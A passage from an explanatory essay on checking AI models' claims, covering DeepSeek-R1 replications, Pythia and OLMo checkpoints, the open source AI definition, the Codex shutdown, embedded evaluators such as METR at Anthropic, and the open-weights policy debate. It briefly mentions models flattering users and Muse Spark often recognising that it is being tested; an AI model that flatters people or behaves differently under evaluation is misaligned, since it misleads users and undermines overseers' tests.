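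Several groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes the main efforts. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed to rebuild the whole training process in public and share its code and data. SimpleRL-Reason, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried the method on small models, and TinyZero, at Berkeley, looked for the cheapest way to get a similar effect. Another group, which studied biases in the design of R1-Zero's training, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best result among open reproductions of R1-Zero at the time.

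These projects are good evidence that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning, since different teams got it to work with their own code, questions and starting models. In the NeurIPS report's terms, they tested whether the result generalises. They are much weaker evidence about R1 itself. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights, almost a hundred times as many as the one that scored 43.3%. Size may explain most of the gap between that score and 77.9%, and the missing questions and training code may explain some of it, but nobody can separate these effects without a full-scale run. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, concluded that the best design for the reinforcement learning and the rewards remained underexplored, although DeepSeek had named its algorithm.

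The first stage of Open-R1's plan was also not independent of R1, because it was to train a model on reasoning text distilled from R1. That can show that R1's outputs make good training material, much as Leela Zero's developers found when they trained on games from ELF OpenGo. Only the second stage, which was to repeat R1-Zero's training without such text, can test whether reasoning emerges from trial and error.

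### What peer review at *Nature* added

*Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At least one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, knew how hard the work was to repeat, because he worked at Hugging Face, which ran the Open-R1 project to reproduce it.

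At the reviewers' request, DeepSeek clarified technical details, said more about its data and safety tests, and described the model in less human terms, though the published paper still mentions an "aha moment". According to the supplementary material, the training that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Guo and colleagues also list the learning rate, the number of steps and other settings for each round of reinforcement learning. Google's mammogram paper in the same journal had left out half of such settings.

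The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and 66,000 general requests used for reinforcement learning. For programming, a table gives 17,000 problems including bug fixes, while the text gives 17,000 competition problems plus 8,000 bug fixes. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference by counting the problems, because DeepSeek published only samples of the data.

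Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs, which would have made its success much less surprising. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI models. Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but thought the replications had shown that the recipe probably works well enough without such copying.

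His argument is reasonable, but when the data are secret, reproductions can make an innocent explanation plausible without showing what DeepSeek did. The secrecy also makes the claim about trial and error hard to check. DeepSeek writes that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out an ability that the model had already learned from that text. Guo and colleagues partly accept this, since they credit the base model with substantial potential. To measure how much of the ability came from each stage of training, someone would have to retrain the base model without the reasoning text.

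Some critics thought the journal had asked for too little. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, calls for mandatory structured documentation of training data and independent audits. An audit would suit this case because an auditor could search DeepSeek's training data for OpenAI's text without DeepSeek having to publish the data.

### Pythia and what checkpoints make possible

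The non-profit research group EleutherAI built Pythia in 2023 so that researchers could study how language models change as they learn. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same public text in the same order. It published the text, the code and 154 checkpoints of each model, saved over 143,000 training steps.

In one experiment, Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI used all of these artefacts to test whether a model does arithmetic better with numbers it has seen often. They counted how often each number appeared in the training text, then gave additions and multiplications to checkpoints from different points in training and compared accuracy on common and rare numbers. They found no clear link up to about step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. After that, models with 2.8 billion weights or more did better on problems with common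 numbers, while the link was largely absent in smaller models.

A program that had learned the general rule for multiplication would do equally well with common and rare numbers, so the result suggests that the larger models were relying partly on their training text. Another possible explanation is that round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Because the counts and the checkpoints are public, a sceptic can leave out the round numbers and see whether the link between frequency and accuracy remains. With only the final weights, nobody could have counted the numbers in the training text or seen when the link appeared.

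Checkpoints also let researchers change one part of training and rerun it. The Pythia team took late checkpoints of several models, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training data, and finished training again. The new models relied less on gender stereotypes than the originals. Since everything else stayed the same, the team could attribute the difference to the pronouns. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Reddit data had made OPT-175B more toxic, but nobody outside Meta could test this the same way.

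### OLMo, Marin and Apertus

AI2 announced OLMo in May 2023 to extend this approach to stronger models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build fully open search agents, credits OLMo with releasing its data, code and evaluation tools along with its checkpoints. Studies from October 2026 use the third generation, Olmo 3, and its update, Olmo 3.1, both from late 2025.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers next train the model on sample answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a separate download for the model after each of these steps. Llama 4 and R1 have no such sequence, but if the finished Olmo 3 model flatters its users, a researcher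 can test each version to find where the flattery began.

OLMo's checkpoints have been useful outside AI research. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, taken between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens into training. It found that as the model learns to handle the form of language, its internal activity starts to predict activity in one hemisphere of the brain better than in the other. The researchers repeated the work on two Pythia models to check that the result wasn't peculiar to OLMo. As far as they knew, no better model under 10 billion weights came with enough checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) drew on Pythia, two generations of OLMo and another fully open project, LLM360. Much of what researchers know about how language models develop therefore comes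 from a handful of model families.

Public training data also let readers look for the source of a surprising statement by a model. AI2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from many other texts. Researchers can also search the data for benchmark questions, which is the direct test for contamination that Llama 4's critics needed. They can do this without relying on the developer's assurances, though they will miss questions that someone reworded.

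Two other projects from 2025 have concentrated on different parts of the process. Marin, started by researchers at Stanford, publishes its experiments while they are under way. Someone proposes an experiment publicly on GitHub, others comment on it, and the results stay there even if it fails. This is a more thorough version of Meta's OPT logbook, and it deals with the selective reporting that private testing on LMArena allowed. Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Its developers concentrated on the legal status of the data and on covering more than a thousand languages.

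A model can also fall short of full openness because of the model it was built on. *Project Greenhouse* excludes DR Tulu, a research agent with a public training process, because its developers started from an open-weight model whose training data and recipe are not fully available. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public training process what the model had learned before that training began.

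The three degrees of openness compare as follows:

| What an outsider wants to check | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the released model earn its advertised score? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the training method work for others? | Hardly, with so little published | Yes, in small models | Yes |
| Did test questions leak into the training data? | Only by indirect signs | Only by indirect signs | Yes, by searching |
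| When did the model learn a skill? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens if one stage changes? | No | Only by rebuilding that stage | Yes, by rerunning it |

### Whether open source AI requires open data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the settled meaning of "open source" for software. Companies were using the term for AI models whose licences restricted use and whose training data were secret, so the OSI published version 1.0 of a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer doesn't have to release the training data, but must describe them in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially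 equivalent system".

*Explaining the concept of Data information*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), compares data information to listing every ingredient in a dish, where each was bought and how to prepare it. The participants who helped draft the Open Source AI Definition had ranked training datasets below training code. The OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also gives a practical reason for not requiring developers to republish their training data. They can't republish much of the text they train on, so such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while companies with closed models trained on everything.

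Critics objected that data are to a model what source code is to a program. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* reports the argument that something derived from data can be open only if the data are open too. Others thought the term "open source" shouldn't apply to AI at all, or that stretching it would make it useless for software. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics were still unconvinced a year later: Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software.

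Some of the definition's supporters publish their own data. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes Stella Biderman, who led Pythia, calling the definition "a necessary step" that would make the largest developers more transparent. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla says the definition already demands more than most supposedly open developers provide.

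RedPajama's rebuild of LLaMA is the best available test of whether a description of the training data is enough. The rebuilt model was somewhat weaker but may count as "substantially equivalent", so the OSI's standard is probably achievable. But the team couldn't explain the shortfall without Meta's data. A description can let people build something similar, but finding out why the original behaves as it does often requires the data, so the critics are right when the purpose is to check claims.

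The dispute over whether developers must release training data doesn't change the result for any of these three models. Llama 4 and R1 fail both standards because neither came with its full training code, and OLMo meets both. The choice of standard matters mainly for developers willing to publish everything except the data. For their models, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three tiers, seems more informative than a yes or no.

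### What full openness costs

Publishing training data exposes developers to lawsuits, because authors can search it for their work. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which included a set of copyrighted books called Books3. The host of Books3 took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Anyone who wants to rerun Pythia's training exactly now has to find an unofficial copy, so even a fully open model can become harder to reproduce.

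Developers have tried two ways around this. Apertus left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including copies made before the request. EleutherAI and its partners assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed, and in 2025 trained two models of 7 billion weights on it. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. The niche that the OSI feared therefore has enough text to train a model of 2023 quality at that size, though nobody has shown that it has enough for a leading one.

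Training is expensive as well. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that computing for its largest model cost about $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding staff and failed experiments. The main pretraining run took 512 GPUs for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 GPUs for 35 days, or about $2 million. One fine-tuning run took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about $18,000. A university group can't repeat the pretraining, but with AI2's checkpoint and data it might afford to repeat the fine-tuning.

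Open models of this kind need funders who don't expect to sell the result. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to AI2's open models, and Apertus used a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer. This funding depends on a few decisions by governments and donors, so over ten years it may be no more reliable than Meta's interest in open weights.

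Fully open models also trail the best ones. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 in late 2025, and R1 had scored 79.8% about eleven months earlier. The test has only 30 problems, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. AI2 had matched a much larger open-weight model on mathematics, and outsiders can search Olmo's training data for the 30 problems, which they can't do with R1's. But R1 was not the strongest model even in January 2025, and companies have released several stronger generations since. The largest Olmo 3 is also far smaller than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights.

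The size of that gap limits what researchers can conclude from fully open models. The link between common numbers and arithmetic appeared only in Pythia's larger models, so a study of the small ones alone would have missed it. Likewise, some behaviours of leading models, such as Muse Spark's frequent recognition that it is being tested, may be rare or absent in a model the size of Olmo 3. To study those behaviours, researchers need access to the leading models, most of which are closed.

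## The Codex shutdown and outside evaluators: checking models that stay closed

Outside researchers can study a leading closed model only by sending text to its developer's servers and working with the replies, so their work depends on the developer keeping the model running. In March 2023, OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex.

### The Codex withdrawal

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. OpenAI released it in August 2021 and offered it as a free trial for more than a year. Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people used it for many things besides programming. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday.

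AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* estimates that about a hundred papers were affected, based on a search that found 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. The search missed papers published elsewhere and work still in draft, and it may have included a few papers that mention Codex without depending on it.

After researchers complained, OpenAI said they could apply to keep using Codex. Applicants filled in a form, and the company decided who could keep access for "a limited period of time", which it did not specify. It told everyone else to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (The Decoder, 2023) describes as probably better at coding.

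Someone checking a paper's claims about a model needs access to that model, even if a better one has replaced it. Suppose a paper reports that Codex solved 40% of a set of programming problems, and a sceptic who repeats the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 55%. The paper may be wrong or the models may differ, and the sceptic can't find out which. Losing the model does less damage when it was only a tool, for instance for sorting survey answers into categories. Another model could do the sorting, and if the conclusion still holds, the result is robust in the NeurIPS report's sense.

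Authors can limit the loss by saving all the model's replies and publishing them with the paper. Readers can then recompute the 40% figure, though they still can't give the model new prompts. Critics of Google's mammogram paper wanted to do a similar check using its predictions and labels.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

Six days before the Codex notice, OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks but no information about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

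Outsiders could still test some of OpenAI's claims through its service. Horace He, a software engineer, gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000. The most likely explanation is that the training data included the older problems and their solutions, though only OpenAI could search the data to confirm this. If so, GPT-4's scores on old programming problems are a poor guide to its ability.

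### One name, two models

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and newspapers reported that GPT-4 was getting worse.

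Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, found that all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was working out whether a number was prime. The test was like checking the leaf classifier only on healthy leaves, where a program that always answers "healthy" gets full marks.

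Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and revised the figures to 84% in March and 51% in June. The March figure doesn't fit well with what Narayanan and Kapoor saw, since a model that calls every number prime would score 50% on a balanced set. Differences in the prompts may explain the mismatch.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test, which counted a program only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 returned it. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so the share that ran fell from 52% to 10%, although many of the programs worked once someone deleted the marks. Their broader point was that the model's behaviour had changed, but there was no clear evidence that its abilities had declined. A change in behaviour alone is still a problem for reproducibility. If a researcher's program fed GPT-4's code straight into a test, the same request would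 have produced very different results in June.

The comparison was possible only because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names. The plain name "GPT-4" moved from one to the other during the summer, so "we used GPT-4" in a paper from that period doesn't identify the version. At the time, OpenAI promised to keep dated versions available for only three months.

### Why an exact repeat may be impossible

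Even a dated version of a model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token partly at random. If users set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question ought to get the same answer.

A model running on a company's servers often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most probable token, because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of the additions inside a model depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which changes from moment to moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are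 almost equally probable, and everything after that token may then differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written for Thinking Machines Lab, reports Horace He's measurements of how much a model's answers to the same request vary. With the temperature at zero, 1,000 identical requests to an open-weight model produced 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd. He then rewrote parts of the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, and got 1,000 identical answers. This fix required control of the weights and the server, which customers of a closed model don't have.

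Strictly speaking, a study of a company-hosted model may be impossible to repeat even in principle, because its conditions include other customers' traffic and any hidden instructions or filters the company used that day, which outsiders can't record or restore. Rounding differences are a minor nuisance for most studies, because they hardly change an average over thousands of answers. Replacing or withdrawing the model is much more serious, because averaging can't make up for the loss of the original.

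### Proposals for researchers, and what became of old models

Anna Rogers, a specialist in language processing, argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that reviewers should stop demanding comparisons with models that are neither open nor reasonably reproducible. Outside researchers don't know what such a model was trained on, so it may have seen the test questions, and they can't be sure it will be the same model next month. In *Using Proprietary Language Models in Academic Research Requires Explicit Justification* (2024), Alexis Palmer, Noah Smith and Arthur Spirling proposed a milder rule, under which researchers could use closed models if they explained why an open one wouldn't do.

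The European Open Source AI Index goes further and concludes from the Codex episode that reproducible research has to use strictly open-source models. This is right for studies that use a model as a tool, since good open models are now available. But it can't be a general rule, because some studies are about the closed product. A study of the advice ChatGPT gives to diabetics, for example, has to use ChatGPT. Asking researchers to justify using a closed model handles both cases.

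AI Snake Oil complained that the companies were running research infrastructure without maintaining it. Some have since done more to keep old models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed the loss to research among the downsides of retiring models. Preserving weights doesn't let anyone use them, though. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, it made an exception and kept the model available to paying users, and to others on request.

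OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days after protests, mostly from people attached to the model as a companion. It removed the model again in February 2026. As with Codex, complaints delayed the removal but did not give users a lasting right of access.

Elon Musk's company xAI took a different approach in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, a model it had already replaced. A researcher who had studied Grok 2.5 through xAI's service could then keep a copy and rerun the tests indefinitely. A company loses fairly little by publishing a retired model's weights, because rivals have usually caught up by then. But a retired model can still be capable enough to do harm, and the company can't take the weights back once they are public.

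### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep control of a capable model while letting other people interact with it. The developer restricts what people can do with the model and prevents them from modifying or copying it to get around the restrictions. Running the model on the developer's servers does both, and OpenAI's service for GPT-3 was an early example.

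Structured access to a model can be shallow or deep, and *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor of the leaf classifier could send in photographs and read the labels. With white-box access, the auditor could also retrain the network and inspect its internal numbers, for instance to see whether it reacts to the leaf or to the background. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as the training photographs, the code and the team's records. The paper notes that auditors can have white-box access without taking a copy of the weights, by working through a special interface or in a secure room.

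Deep access would in principle allow almost every check that a fully open model allows. But only people the company admits can run those checks, and only for as long as it lets them. Everyone else has to trust their report because the public can't repeat the checks.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were offering outsiders this deeper access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to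 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see this information on the public's behalf and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". OpenAI had sketched much the same idea in the GPT-4 report three and a half years earlier. In mid-November 2026 it announced four assessors in *Our First Phase of Embedded Assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

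The terms have been changing quickly:

| Arrangement | Access | Can the company block publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October 2026, on older terms | The internal version of the report | Yes | Any part; Anthropic made none |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No | Anthropic can require them for sensitive information |
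| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | No, but it can request delays | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut it but did neither. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that under the new terms the company could no longer silence its evaluators. But evaluators who see more confidential information also write reports with more for the company to remove.

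Some critics had dismissed the plan before Anthropic published the terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the same people. METR also gets free use of the companies' models, according to its website, though it took no payment from Anthropic for its work there in the autumn.

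Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, does take payment. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

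Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record doesn't suggest it's afraid to disagree. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

### Testing the arrangement: is Anthropic speeding up?

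METR's most ambitious assessment so far examined whether AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. The answer bears on how much time governments have to prepare for more capable systems, but much of the evidence is confidential. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records on computing, staffing and benchmark scores.

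METR based its central measurement on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" as fast for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

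Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but nobody outside the company can run them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

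According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove what "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing and that METR's conclusions depend on them.

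For someone who wants to check the claims, the position is roughly this:

| Claim | Could METR check it? | Can a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models earn their benchmark scores | Yes | Yes, while Anthropic still serves them |
| Its unreleased models score higher still | From company records | No |
| The index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Yes, with wide uncertainty | Only in part |
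| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | By judgement, partly from redacted evidence | No |
| Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities as it says | No; Anthropic dropped this check midway | No |

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could read the private version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought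 they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have discovered this from the public report, or even from the weights of a released Claude model.

So METR verified some of Anthropic's claims, but readers can't verify METR's own claims. If METR misread the evidence on bottlenecks, nobody outside Anthropic could notice. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of the team had talked with Anthropic about a role, received an offer during those talks, and declined it. METR disclosed this and sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but readers have to take that review on trust too.

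Shareholders similarly rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the ledgers. But auditors have legal duties and common standards, and they can be sued. Evaluators of AI companies have almost none of these safeguards yet.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to assess from outside because publishing details of a faster way to train models raises both commercial and safety concerns. The details would help competitors and might speed up a race that Amodei says should slow down. OpenAI likewise cited competition and safety together in 2023. Anthropic could show the same evidence to another evaluator, without publishing it, and ask for an independent estimate. If two teams that had not conferred both arrived at about 1.9, readers would have much better grounds for believing it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a related point when METR moved in, saying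 that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Mowshowitz favours a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would give the full evidence to people whom Anthropic can't turn away.

### Proofs that need no trust

On 30 November 2026, less than four weeks after METR's assessment, Anthropic published four papers that anyone can check. They present new results that an internal Claude model found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a faster attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are in Lean, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

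Lean is a free program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A mathematician normally has to read a proof to believe it, and may miss a gap. With Lean, a sceptic can run the file instead. The sceptic still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, to make sure that the formal version means what the paper says it means, and check which assumptions the proof relies on. All of this is usually far shorter than the proof. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the steps, or whether they were found by luck.

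Buckheit and Donoho complained in 1995 that a figure without its software is like a theorem without its proof. Anthropic has now published theorems with their proofs but withheld the model that found them, and readers can still check the theorems. The verification argument supports releasing what a checker needs, which for a theorem is the proof, so it gives no reason to release the model.

Lean can't test the separate claim that a Claude model found the proofs. The files would look the same if Anthropic's mathematicians had supplied the key idea, or if the model had failed on 500 other problems first. To predict what such a model could do to the codes now in use, people need to know how much help it had, how many attempts it made and how much computing it used. The results do show a minimum level of ability, since whoever found them could do something that no one had published before. AlphaGo's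 public matches gave similar evidence of strength without outsiders seeing its code.

To test the claim about the model, outside cryptographers could choose fresh problems, agree in advance on the time and computing allowed, and watch the model work on Anthropic's servers. Lean could check any resulting proofs. The cryptographers wouldn't need the weights, but they would need Anthropic's permission and a record of every attempt, including failures.

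## The US inquiry into open weights and the policy debate since GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI set off a public dispute over whether outsiders should have a model's weights. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million weights. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". An analyst at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt and complained that the decision made the work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision.

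Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, makes a scientific objection to withholding models. Zhang thought nobody would doubt OpenAI's result, but only because the company had published its earlier work. He warned that if withholding became normal, less honest groups could make claims that nobody could check. He accepted that society has to restrict access to what he called destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses. But he classed text generators, along with Photoshop, as deceptive technologies, which he said lose most of their power once the public knows about them.

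OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-2 in stages. It published larger versions in May and August and let four research organisations study the full model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the time between releases allowed for analysis of risks and benefits. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In November OpenAI published the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

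By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, planned to release his own version in defiance of the company, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, as 43.8 on one standard test, against 18.7 for OpenAI's. He had used at least as much hardware but lacked some of the training details. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues came much closer in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling built that model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, but got similar perplexities on most datasets and published their weights before OpenAI did.

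Zhang's objection and OpenAI's caution both look weaker after these rebuilds. Outsiders could use the description to rebuild the model and roughly check the result without the weights, and a group that wanted to misuse such a model could have built one the same way. Rebuilding a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so withholding the weights delays copying for longer, but far fewer people can check the result by rebuilding.

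### What the Commerce Department asked and heard

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to report on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public in February 2024 about the risks and benefits of such models and the right policy for them. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

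The order covered only "dual-use" models, defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks.

NTIA says its findings rest in large part on the comments and on meetings with experts. It drew several scientific arguments for open weights from them. Universities and non-profits that can't afford to train a large model can still study one. More groups can reproduce and validate one another's results. Findings on open models may also hold for closed ones, whose developers allow less access. Outside auditors can test whether a company's internal safety checks were effective.

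NTIA accepted most of this with reservations. It noted that researchers also need computing power and often the training data, which releasing the weights doesn't provide. On audits it went further than the evidence allows, writing that access to weights is "necessary for most useful testing". Horace He, working without the weights, sent GPT-4 twenty programming problems through OpenAI's service and found strong signs that it had seen its test questions. Companies can also give auditors the weights without releasing them to the public, so the audit argument supports wide release only if companies would otherwise deny auditors access.

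NTIA weighed those benefits against several risks:

| Risk | What open weights add | Why NTIA was unsure, or limited in what it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Users can strip out safeguards and retrain the model on specialist data | No model in 2024 gave more help than the internet, and weapon-makers also need skill, materials and a laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers can adapt a model cheaply and out of the developer's sight | Free hacking tools already existed, and defenders can use the models too |
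| Sexual images of children and of real people without consent | Far more such images, made with little skill | NTIA saw a clear added risk, but the models responsible were too small for the inquiry |
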